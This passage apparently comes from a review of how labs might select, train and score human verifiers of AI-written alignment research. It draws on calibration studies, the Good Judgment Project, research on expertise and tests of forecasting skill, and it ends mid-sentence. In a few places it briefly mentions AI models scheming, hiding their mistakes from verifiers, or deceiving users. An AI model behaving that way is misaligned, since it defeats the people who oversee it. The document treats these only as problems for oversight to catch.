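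Eight researchers who studied probability judgement, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, took the same test. They knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they overcorrected. Their average confidence was 7 percentage points below their accuracy, and their calibration error was nearly as large as the untrained group's.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn against reading too much into the trained group's good result. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. Ideally, confidence would rise by ten points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. It rose by about three in the trained group, no better than in the untrained group, and by only six even among the experts. The test was about as hard as the training questions, so the training may simply have taught people the right average confidence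 for questions of that difficulty.

Verifiers who learn to be calibrated on one AI model's work could easily keep the same level of confidence when its successor makes fewer mistakes or hides them better. A lab would need to test their calibration again whenever it changed the agents.

Feedback does not always work, either. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict from five cues whether a prospective juror supported physician-assisted suicide. Participants could also look up the prediction of an equation that was right 77% of the time. They rarely did, performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. Telling them the outcomes or giving them ordinary calibration feedback made no difference, but more intensive calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence and led them to rely more on the equation. Verifiers who overrate their own judgement may similarly ignore useful tools.

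### Teaching the subject

Stone and Opel separately tested two kinds of training, one on people's own confidence and one on the subject they had to judge. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, one group saw graphs of their own calibration and heard a few minutes of advice, mainly to be careful with extreme answers. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on how to recognise the periods and took a short quiz. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides, half hard and half easy.

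| Before → after | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: overconfidence (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Hard slides: resolution | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Easy slides: correct | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
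| Easy slides: resolution | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Calibration feedback made people less overconfident, largely because they stopped saying 0% or 100%, but they got no better at telling the periods apart. The lecture greatly improved discrimination on the hard slides. On the easy slides, it made people more accurate but raised their confidence even more. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented its rules too categorically, so students thought they had learned more than they had.

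The evidence for calibration feedback is weaker than it looks in the table. On the hard slides, overconfidence fell more with feedback than in the control group, but the difference was barely statistically significant. On the easy slides, the difference could be due to chance.

A course on the typical flaws of AI-written papers would resemble the art history lecture. It should help verifiers tell sound work from unsound, but it might make them overconfident unless they also saw how often their confident verdicts were wrong.

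### Intelligence analysts

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours and combines practice tests and feedback with two techniques for adjusting confidence. In the "equivalent bet", a person imagines choosing between two bets that could win them $1,000, one on their answer being right and one on a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. They should lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel and raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer. In a "premortem", they assume their answer is wrong and try to explain why.

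Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. They also gave ranges for the populations of 20 cities, and were supposed to be 90% sure that each range contained the true figure. Over both rounds, only about 56% of the ranges contained it. The course considerably reduced this overconfidence. But the analysts were underconfident on the true-or-false questions before the course, and it made them more so. Their accuracy slipped from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by even more.

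Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered people's confidence and did not help them sense when they were right. They had no control group, so part of the change may come from taking the test twice. The course would have looked very effective if they had used only the population ranges, and harmful if they had used only the true-or-false questions.

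*Categorical Confidence*, by Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, similarly suggests that the few earlier procedures that reduced overconfidence may have given people hints about how to change the confidence levels they reported, without improving their sense of how much they knew.

A lab should therefore find out whether each verifier is overconfident or underconfident before training them. If a verifier is underconfident, a course on the dangers of overconfidence will lead them to send even more sound work for a second review. A lab might accept the extra reviews when deciding whether to deploy a dangerous model, but they would waste a lot of time on routine experiments.

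### A one-hour course in forecasting

The largest experiments on training come from the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update their estimates until each question closed.

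Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report on the first two years. They randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The more successful of their two training modules took about 45 minutes and taught people to:

- start from a reference class, meaning how often similar events have happened before
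- average the estimates of existing models, polls and expert panels
- extrapolate trends in quantities that change gradually
- watch out for overconfidence, neglect of base rates, and the habit of looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

The other module taught people to imagine a wider range of possible futures and to use decision trees, and it helped less.

The table shows average scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On yes-or-no questions, this makes their scores twice as large as those above, so always answering 50% gives 0.5.

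| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability module | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability module | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Training had a clear overall benefit in both years, although in the second year the effect was significant only in the middle weeks when each period was considered separately. Working in a team helped more than training did. In the second year, untrained team members scored 0.38, 0.32 and 0.16 in the three periods.

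*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the analysis to all four years. Training took less than an hour a year and improved scores by 6% to 11%. For a calibrated forecaster who is always equally sure and starts with a score of 0.40, this is about the same as going from being right 72% of the time to 75% to 77%. That gain is modest, but it took little training and lasted for a whole season of eight to ten months. Chang and colleagues expect more intensive training to do better, and say future work should isolate which parts of the module helped. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice) found similarly modest improvements in business students who trained for under half an hour and then forecast American football games.

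Unlike Stone and Opel's calibration feedback, the module improved discrimination as well as calibration, probably because it also taught people how to learn about the event. Looking up how often similar events have happened helps people separate likely events from unlikely ones, whereas seeing a graph of their past overconfidence does not.

Good forecasting methods can still produce a bad score on a single question. In one case, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea within four months. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as time passed. Then, with three weeks left, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). A lab would be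 wrong to judge a verifier or a training course by one memorable failure.

### How the choice of score changes the verdict

In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) dispute that the training improved foresight. They point out that the usual Brier score averages a person's errors only over the days when they had a forecast in place, so someone who waits until the answer is almost obvious can score very well.

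Their preferred score counts a day without a forecast as if the person had given every outcome an equal chance (50% on a yes-or-no question). It also gives later days more weight, because forecasting gets easier as information arrives and late errors are harder to excuse:

time-weighted score = Σ (t × error on day t) / Σ t

Schuler and colleagues rescored 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions from the four tournaments. Training and teamwork were both associated with slightly better results on the usual score, but neither had a detectable effect on the time-weighted score.

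A small example shows how this can happen. A question stays open for ten days, and the event then occurs. One forecaster says 70% from the first day. Another waits until the sixth day and then says 80%. On the scale from 0 to 1, their scores are:

| | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Brier score | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Missing days count as 50%, all days equal | 0.090 | 0.145 |
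| Missing days count as 50%, later days count more | 0.090 | 0.097 |

The late forecaster does better on the usual score but worse on the other two. Counting the missing days causes the reversal, because the extra weight on later days helps the late forecaster. The tournament data fit this explanation, since training also had no detectable effect on the score that counts missing days but weights all days equally.

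Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings may have delayed people's forecasts. Mellers and colleagues had earlier found that trained forecasters still did better after accounting for when they started and how often they updated. Both findings can hold if trained people forecast more accurately once they start but lose that advantage through the days they miss. Schuler and colleagues could also have missed a small benefit, because they tested 29 variables and therefore set a strict threshold for significance.

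The right way for a lab to score its verifiers depends on how they work. If each verifier must rate a fixed set of papers by a deadline, nobody gains by waiting, and the usual Brier score is fine. If verifiers can choose what to rate, the lab should count the papers they skip, or whoever picks the easiest ones will look best.

Giving later verdicts more weight is harder to justify. Schuler and colleagues argue that someone who was right early and wrong late was probably lucky at first. That is a reasonable point about measuring skill, but a correct doubt raised early can save most of the resources a project would use, while the same doubt raised in the final week saves almost nothing.

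### What a lab gains from calibrated verifiers

Calibration is mainly useful for deciding which verdicts need a second opinion. Suppose a calibrated verifier reads 100 papers and gives 60 of them a 95% chance of being sound and the other 40 a 70% chance. About 15 papers are then unsound, 3 in the first group and 12 in the second. If the lab sent only the second group to another reader, it would recheck 80% of the unsound papers by rereading 40% of the total. If the verifier were overconfident and only 80% of the first group were sound, that group would contain 12 unsound papers instead of 3, and nobody would recheck them.

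This also takes discrimination, because Ana's "60%" for every paper would not help the lab choose. Experts seem to have some of this ability, since those in SciPredict picked out the predictable experiments.

Calibration does not help a verifier find the errors they have missed. In the example, the lab knows that about 3 of the 60 trusted papers are unsound, but not which ones. A verifier who doesn't think to check file names has no reason to doubt the scheming test whose file name reveals that it is a test. They can allow for unknown mistakes by saying 90% instead of 99%, but this lowers their confidence in every paper equally, so the unsound ones are just as hard to find.

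Errors that many papers share can also make a sensible verifier look miscalibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) shows that people who do not learn the outcomes as they go can expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose ten claims all stand or fall with one theory, and the theory has a 90% chance of being true. A sensible verifier gives each claim 90%, but will look miscalibrated whatever happens, because either all ten claims are true or none is. The paper suggests that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

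That seems too pessimistic for crisp tasks, where a lab can give verifiers hundreds of separate claims and then tell them the answers. For hard-to-supervise tasks, a good record on benchmark results is only indirect evidence that a verifier is right to be 90% sure a test would catch a scheming model. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training failed to carry over even between some tests of ordinary probability judgement.

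## Whether experience makes a better judge

A lab that needs verifiers will probably turn first to its senior researchers. The usual argument that they judge better than their juniors depends mainly on the claim that practice builds skill, which holds only under certain conditions. The argument also requires that they have judged more research, which is less certain than it looks, because senior alignment researchers have mostly judged work by people, and nobody has judged agents' research for long.

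### When practice builds skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they had expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict the outcome, and people must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

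Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about specific cases identified the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock picking fails the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

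Long-range political forecasting seems to fail it too. Kahneman and Klein describe Philip Tetlock's study of highly educated, experienced political experts, whose long-term forecasts turned out no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task and not the experts, since large historical events are too complex to foresee. (The Good Judgment Project's forecasters, who did improve with training, answered questions with much nearer deadlines.)

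Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traces the old disagreement about experts to the fields researchers chose to study. The sceptics had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while others had studied static fields such as physics. He lists livestock judges, astronomers and insurance analysts as professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts as professions without it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

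Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking the money customers owe and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. A senior alignment researcher could similarly be excellent at finding bugs in training code and no better than a beginner at telling whether a model is scheming. Success at the first task could also make them overconfident about the second.

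### The feedback that verifiers get

The four judgements a verifier makes differ a lot in how well they meet the two conditions:

| Judgement | Regular cues | Feedback in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Yes for bugs and leaked test data, fewer for invalid experiments | Quick on reported errors, little on missed ones |
| Proposal appraisal | Some, at least where a benchmark decides | Quick, but only on proposals that someone carries out |
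| Direction-setting | Unknown | Years late, and none on directions nobody took |
| Overall assessment | Unknown | Almost none unless a model visibly causes harm |

Verifiers soon learn whether a bug they reported was real, because someone can rerun the code, but they usually don't find out about the flaws they missed. Years of reviewing could therefore teach them to raise fewer false alarms without helping them catch more errors.

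Appraising proposals offers the best conditions for learning, now that agents can test many ideas in hours. A trained model picked the winner in 77% of Wen's pairs of ideas, so written descriptions do contain usable cues. The researchers in that study had surely seen many ideas succeed and fail, but people rarely write down their predictions and check them later. Even if they did this, they might not match the model, since Kahneman and Klein note that people are worse than algorithms at finding weak cues and using them consistently.

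Feedback on research directions is slow and may also mislead. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A prominent researcher who calls a problem important could be misled in a similar but milder way. Others start working on the problem, papers and citations follow, and the researcher seems to have been right whether or not the problem was important.

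Overall assessments of safety have a similar problem. Suppose a verifier approves ten models in a row, each with a 5% chance of causing serious harm. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them does. The verifier would then have a perfect record and would seem to have good reason to keep approving similar models. The verifier's confidence is a poor safeguard against this mistake. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality, so people put too much trust in evidence that is flimsy and redundant. Ten papers that all assume the same unexamined theory are evidence of this kind.

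### Gatekeepers and juniors

The most direct recent comparison of senior and junior judges comes from management research. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced 120 published articles, 30 from each of four journal tiers, to short pitches. Each pitch gave the research question and its theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, journal name and author names. Two groups then rated the pitches on a four-level scale that matched the tiers. The senior group was 48 "gatekeepers", who were editors and editorial board members of leading journals, and the junior group was 174 doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

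| | Gatekeepers | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Majority vote with panels of equal size | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Ratings per pitch | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Approximate time per pitch | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed comparably. But the gatekeepers were slightly more accurate on every measure, and they worked faster. Their individual lead of 4.5 percentage points could be due to chance, because they gave only 384 ratings. If the lead is real, a gatekeeper judges about one more pitch in every 22 correctly than a junior does. Among the gatekeepers, accuracy did not depend on career stage, confidence or familiarity with the topic.

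The gap is smaller than one might expect, given that people like the gatekeepers decide what these journals publish. They have also read many articles knowing where each appeared, but that is different from guessing first and then finding out. The pitches contained more information than either group used, since a small language model trained on 4,479 other pitches with known tiers got 59.2% right.

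This study can't show who is better at recognising sound research, because a journal's tier reflects the opinions of earlier gatekeepers and the seniors had no chance to use any skill they had in judging methods and results. The study is relevant to choosing among undeveloped ideas, where a lab might be most tempted to defer to a senior researcher's taste.

### Status and accuracy

Other studies compare experts' standing with their accuracy on factual questions. For *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The participants introduced themselves, then privately predicted how well they and everyone else would do on questions from their field. They answered five to ten such questions alone, discussed their answers and answered again.

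Participants' ratings of their own expertise correlated with their peers' ratings at 0.85 overall, even though in some workshops most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. Peers gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, but these ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop, before or after discussion.

Burgman and colleagues are right that status is a poor guide to performance, but it may have some value. Each workshop had at most 25 people, too few to detect a weak relationship. The average of the six correlations between status and accuracy, with more weight on the larger groups, was about 0.19 in both rounds. That falls just short of statistical significance and would explain only about 4% of the differences in accuracy between people. After discussion, the group's average answer was usually at least as accurate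 as the original answer of its most respected member, so asking the whole group was a better strategy than finding that person.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 kinds of payment and psychological incentive would affect people's effort at a task. Among the experts, accuracy was unrelated to citations, academic rank, field or experience with the setting. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the results better than the non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from best to worst. A verifier choosing between proposals mostly needs to rank them, so on this evidence a lab could gain less from expertise than the experts' advantage in predicting size suggests.

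Some knowledge of the subject still seems to help. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* studied 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their performance did not clearly differ by age, title or affiliation, but those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who had published none. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that people with a relevant formal qualification were right about 85% of the time, compared with 73% for those with little work experience. Qualification made a significant difference to accuracy, but years of work did not. However, damaged skin has visible cues that a course can teach, which may be less true of alignment research.

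These results would fit a threshold, where a judge needs enough knowledge to understand the question but gains little from further seniority. Besides requiring higher salaries, choosing by seniority may produce a panel of people with similar backgrounds. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* points out that the conventional criteria tend to select older people, and often men. Judges with similar backgrounds may well share blind spots, which adding more of them to the panel would not fix.

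### Experienced reviewers

Reviewing for a journal is closer to a verifier's daily work than answering factual questions is. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) studied an emergency medicine journal whose editors rate every review from 1 to 5, comparing the ratings of 2,856 reviews with the backgrounds of the 306 people who wrote them. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Serving on grant panels, serving on an editorial board and working in a university-run hospital each had some association with quality. But given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a model that used every trait would have identified the better one only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

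The journal had already stopped using persistently poor reviewers, and editors rated only 189 of the reviews unsatisfactory, so there was less variation to predict than in an unselected group. But the earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise had similar results. Black and colleagues (1998) studied reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ* and found that being under 40 and having training in epidemiology or statistics were associated with better reviews, though together these traits explained 2% of the variation in quality. In a 1983 study by Stossel, the reviewers with the highest rank and reputation had the lowest proportion of good reviews and refused the most requests.

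Evans and colleagues found that reviewers had an 87% chance of producing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, were known to the editor and didn't know who had written the paper. Reviewers with none of these features had a 7% chance. Only 4% of reviewers had all four, so this comparison is between two extremes. Editors may also have given higher ratings to people they knew.

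To see how practice affects individual reviewers, which comparing older reviewers with younger ones cannot show, Callaham and McCulloch followed 1,500 reviewers at the same journal through almost 15,000 reviews over 14 years. Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review* reports that ratings declined for 92% of them. Science News' *Peer review* puts the average decline at about 0.04 points a year on the five-point scale. At that rate, a reviewer would take more than 12 years to lose half a point, roughly the smallest change that would matter to an editor. The lack of improvement matters more than the decline, because these reviewers had years of practice at the task on which editors rated them.

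Falling ratings may reflect effort more than ability. Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers could be more motivated and have fewer competing duties. If so, senior researchers might do better when verification is their main job than when they fit it in between other work. These studies all measure editors' ratings of reviews, which are only loosely related to whether the reviewer found the paper's real flaws.

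### Whether judges must be able to do the research

Even if seniority matters little among researchers, someone who could not do the research at all may still be unable to judge it. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that such a person would be like a client who demands seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them drawn in green ink. The client does not understand the subject well enough to ask for something possible. They also can't tell a real expert from a confident impostor, so they can't choose the right person to hire or, in the case of AI, the right behaviour to reward in training. Worst of all, they don't notice when the work has failed, so they never try to fix it.

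In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's internal processing and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model is not trying to deceive them and trusts its answer. But a prediction of likely text is no evidence that the plan will work, even if no deception is involved. Wentworth expects many people to spot this mistake and is more worried about subtler ones.

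A reviewer replies below the essay that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. Otherwise, someone who had solved alignment would find it no easier to convince others than someone with a wrong solution, and open debate would hardly ever favour the truth. The reviewer grants that an AI system might deceive its users and that a reckless lab might follow bad advice from its own AI.

Checking is clearly easier when people can recognize the right answer once they see it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle in which people look for a word connected to "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", but everyone accepts it. Weaker grandmasters could see that Bobby Fischer's moves were good when someone led them through the reasoning, although they would not have found the moves themselves. Most people who could check a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis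 could surely not discover one. Checkers still need some expertise. Only someone who reads Lean would spot the mistake in a false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that person need not be able to prove the real theorem.

The reply is much weaker for error detection. To approve a paper, a verifier has to conclude that it has no serious flaw, and looking for a flaw nobody has pointed out is itself a creative task. The scientists in Kim's study accepted most of the criticisms they were shown, but two reviewers of the same paper rarely made the same criticisms.

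People also skip checks they could easily do. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of students at the most selective American universities make this mistake, and up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

Wentworth's argument is most convincing for hard-to-supervise tasks, where a wrong answer looks right and nothing visibly fails afterwards. No study described here compares people who can do alignment research with people who can only follow it, so labs have to use their judgement about how much research ability a verifier needs. A reasonable minimum is being able to explain why an experiment supports its conclusion and what could make it misleading. Beyond that, a lab would do better to select candidates by testing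 them than by their years of experience.

According to Wentworth, the client needs to understand how to align AI systems much more capable than people, and a career in alignment does not guarantee that understanding. Many techniques that work on weaker systems may not work on more capable ones. A senior researcher who built a reputation on those techniques may have had plenty of practice and clear feedback, but on a different problem.

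## Tests that pick out good judges

The forecasting tournament is the most thoroughly studied way of selecting judges by testing them. Many people estimate the probabilities of many future events, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. The organisers then check whether the best forecasters stay among the best on new questions. Without that check, they could mistake luck for skill. If 1,000 people guessed at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about 11 of them would get at least nine right. Wen and colleagues' figure for the best researcher on each topic could reflect luck in the same way.

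### How much of a good record is skill

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) looked for lasting skill in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The study followed 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. The tournament had 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012, and people answered an average of 121. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% for guessing.

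People could choose which questions to answer and could have improved their scores by picking easy ones, so Mellers and colleagues compared each score with other people's scores on the same question. After the first 25 questions had closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. They had answered only about 15 questions each on average, but the best group stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. This gap is large, since people's average scores on the same scale had a standard deviation of only 0.29.

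Working conditions explain some of this consistency, since some forecasters had training or worked in teams. But training correlated with accuracy at only 0.17 and teamwork at 0.30, so together they would account for about 12% of the differences in accuracy between people. Most of the consistency must have come from the forecasters themselves, including how hard they tried.

The people at the top in any one season have usually been lucky as well as skilful, and they tend to fall back when their luck changes. This is regression to the mean, and the correlation between seasons determines its size:

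expected lead next season = correlation × lead this season

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to identify skilled forecasters, reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' ranks in consecutive seasons. The Good Judgment Project called the top 2% each year "superforecasters". If scores follow a bell curve, this group averages 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the year of selection. With a correlation of 0.44, the group should average about 1.1 above it a year later, which is around the 86th percentile. If scores were pure luck, the group would fall back to the 50th, so the scores partly reflect skill, but the group would still lose more than half of its lead.

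The actual superforecasters held up better than this. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they defied the expected regression to the mean two years in a row. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports some regression, but also that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. However, the organisers had put them in elite teams, and teamwork improves accuracy. Their stability therefore reflects both selection and better working conditions, and how much each contributed is unknown.

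### Five kinds of predictor

A lab may not be able to wait a season, so it would help to know what else predicts accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the possible predictors into five families and compare many of them on the same data, from 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone. They split each person's questions at random into two halves. When a measure came from the forecasts themselves, they calculated it on one half and correlated it with accuracy on the other. In the table, a positive number means people who scored higher on the measure were more accurate.

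| Family | Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Overall score | 0.74 |
| | Discrimination | 0.57 |
| | Calibration | 0.36 |
| Intersubjective | Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | Making small updates | 0.45 |
| | Updating often | 0.32 |
| | Confident first forecasts | 0.15 |
| | Number of questions answered | −0.25 |
| Traits | Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
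| | Open-mindedness (self-rated) | 0.10 |
| | Conscientiousness (self-rated) | −0.13 |
| Expertise | Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| | Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| | Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is the best predictor, even though each half contained only about 21 questions. Most of the forecasters were fairly well calibrated, so the best differed from the rest more in discrimination. This is discouraging for a lab that hopes to produce good verifiers through training, because Stone and Opel's calibration feedback did not improve discrimination.

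Good forecasters tended to update in small steps as news came in, say from 60% to 65% to 72%, while weaker ones made big jumps. But a person may need a big jump to correct a bad first forecast, in which case telling people to make smaller updates would not help. It is also unclear how the finding applies to a verifier who gives one verdict on a finished paper and receives no further news. It seems more relevant to direction-setting, where results keep arriving and a person can change course.

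What people do predicts accuracy better than what they say about themselves. Forecasters who rated themselves as experts were no more accurate than others, while those who made confident first forecasts were slightly more accurate. In well-known earlier work, Philip Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory. But self-ratings on this scale did not significantly predict accuracy in the later tournaments. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that a questionnaire becomes less useful once people know which answers look good.

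Forecasters' written explanations also give some indication of their accuracy. In two studies covered by the review, people who mentioned reference classes more often were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32. People who wrote more about the future were less accurate. A lab could look for such habits in verifiers' explanations of their verdicts.

Many of these measures overlap, so Atanasov and Himmelstein also tested which of them add information about a forecaster's skill when a tournament has collected forecasts but has no outcomes yet. Closeness to the crowd's forecasts was the most useful measure, followed by confidence and updating. Intelligence tests added very little. Open-mindedness, knowledge, education and self-rated expertise added nothing.

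### Scoring people before the outcome is known

An intersubjective measure scores a judge's answers against those of other judges. The simplest kind is the proxy score, which treats the crowd's average as a stand-in for the outcome. Suppose a panel estimates the chance that each of three new training methods will beat the original model, and nobody has tried them yet:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
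|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Mia | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Quinn | 30% | 50% | 90% |

Mia's score is the average, across the methods, of the squared difference between her estimate and the panel's average. Her squared differences are 0.01, 0 and 0.01, which average about 0.007. Quinn's are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.08. A lower score is better, so Mia did better than Quinn.

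The method rests on a simple piece of algebra. Let p be a person's estimate and c the crowd's average. If c really is the probability of the event, then

expected squared error = (p − c)² + c × (1 − c)

The second term is the same for everyone (0.21 for each method here), so the people closest to the crowd also have the best expected accuracy. If methods 1 and 3 work and method 2 fails, Mia's average squared error is 0.10 and Quinn's is 0.25, as the proxy scores predicted. But if the panel was wrong about methods 1 and 2, so that method 1 fails and methods 2 and 3 work, Mia's error is 0.43 and Quinn's is 0.12.

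In political forecasting, the crowd's forecast is usually good enough to stand in for the outcome when scoring individual forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues compared pairs of forecasters and found that the one with the better proxy score over 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe a later study of 175 people and 11 events, in which proxy scores correlated with accuracy at 0.66 on the same events and about 0.44 on different ones. The scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones.

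The assumption that closeness to the crowd indicates accuracy is much weaker for alignment research. Majority votes among Wen's researchers were no more accurate than guessing, so agreeing with such a crowd is not evidence of accuracy. On hard-to-supervise tasks, where people share the same mistaken view, a proxy score would reward the people whose judgments best match that view.

The Bayesian Truth Serum can give credit to a minority that is right. People give their own answer and estimate how many others will agree with it. The organisers then favour whichever answer is more common than people expected. Suppose a panel reviews the scheming test whose file name reveals that it is a test. Only 30% of the panel call it invalid, but on average people expected just 10% to do so. "Invalid" is therefore surprisingly popular, and the organisers choose it over the majority's answer. The method relies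 on someone noticing the file name, and it works because a person who spots a trap often realises that others will fall into it. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, it does better than ordinary voting on questions where the obvious answer is wrong.

### Tests that take an hour or less

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein et al., 2024) describes a one-hour test whose scores account for 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as known superforecasters. Some of its tasks measure how sensitive people are to base rates and how correctly they revise a probability when new evidence arrives. These abilities predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. But a lab that set its cut-off at the 75th percentile would have turned away a third of the superforecasters.

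Scoring the test takes longer than the hour needed to take it, because it includes real forecasting questions. These take a month or more to resolve, according to the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project. The newsletter also reports that an earlier version of the test explained more than 60% of the variance, and that the cognitive tasks alone, which a lab can score immediately, explained about 40%.

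In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked which of these tasks are worth the time. They gave 170 people, and then another 1,194, a set of cognitive tests that produced 20 separate scores. Both groups also predicted the future values of economic, political and other statistics. Overall test performance correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 in the first group and about 0.67 in the second.

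An adaptive test uses a person's results so far to choose what to ask next. Merkle and colleagues first estimated how informative each test is about people at different levels of ability. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person. A computer then updates the estimate of the person's ability, picks the remaining test that would be most informative at that level, and repeats this until the person has taken every test. When they replayed the first group's results this way, the order was nearly the same for everyone, so a lab could use a fixed order instead.

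Two short tests gave the most information per minute. One was cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles like the bat and ball, where the obvious answer is wrong. The other measured denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because nine is the bigger number. Each takes two or three minutes. A test of matrix patterns was also very informative but takes 11 minutes. In the first group, longer batteries predicted accuracy only slightly better:

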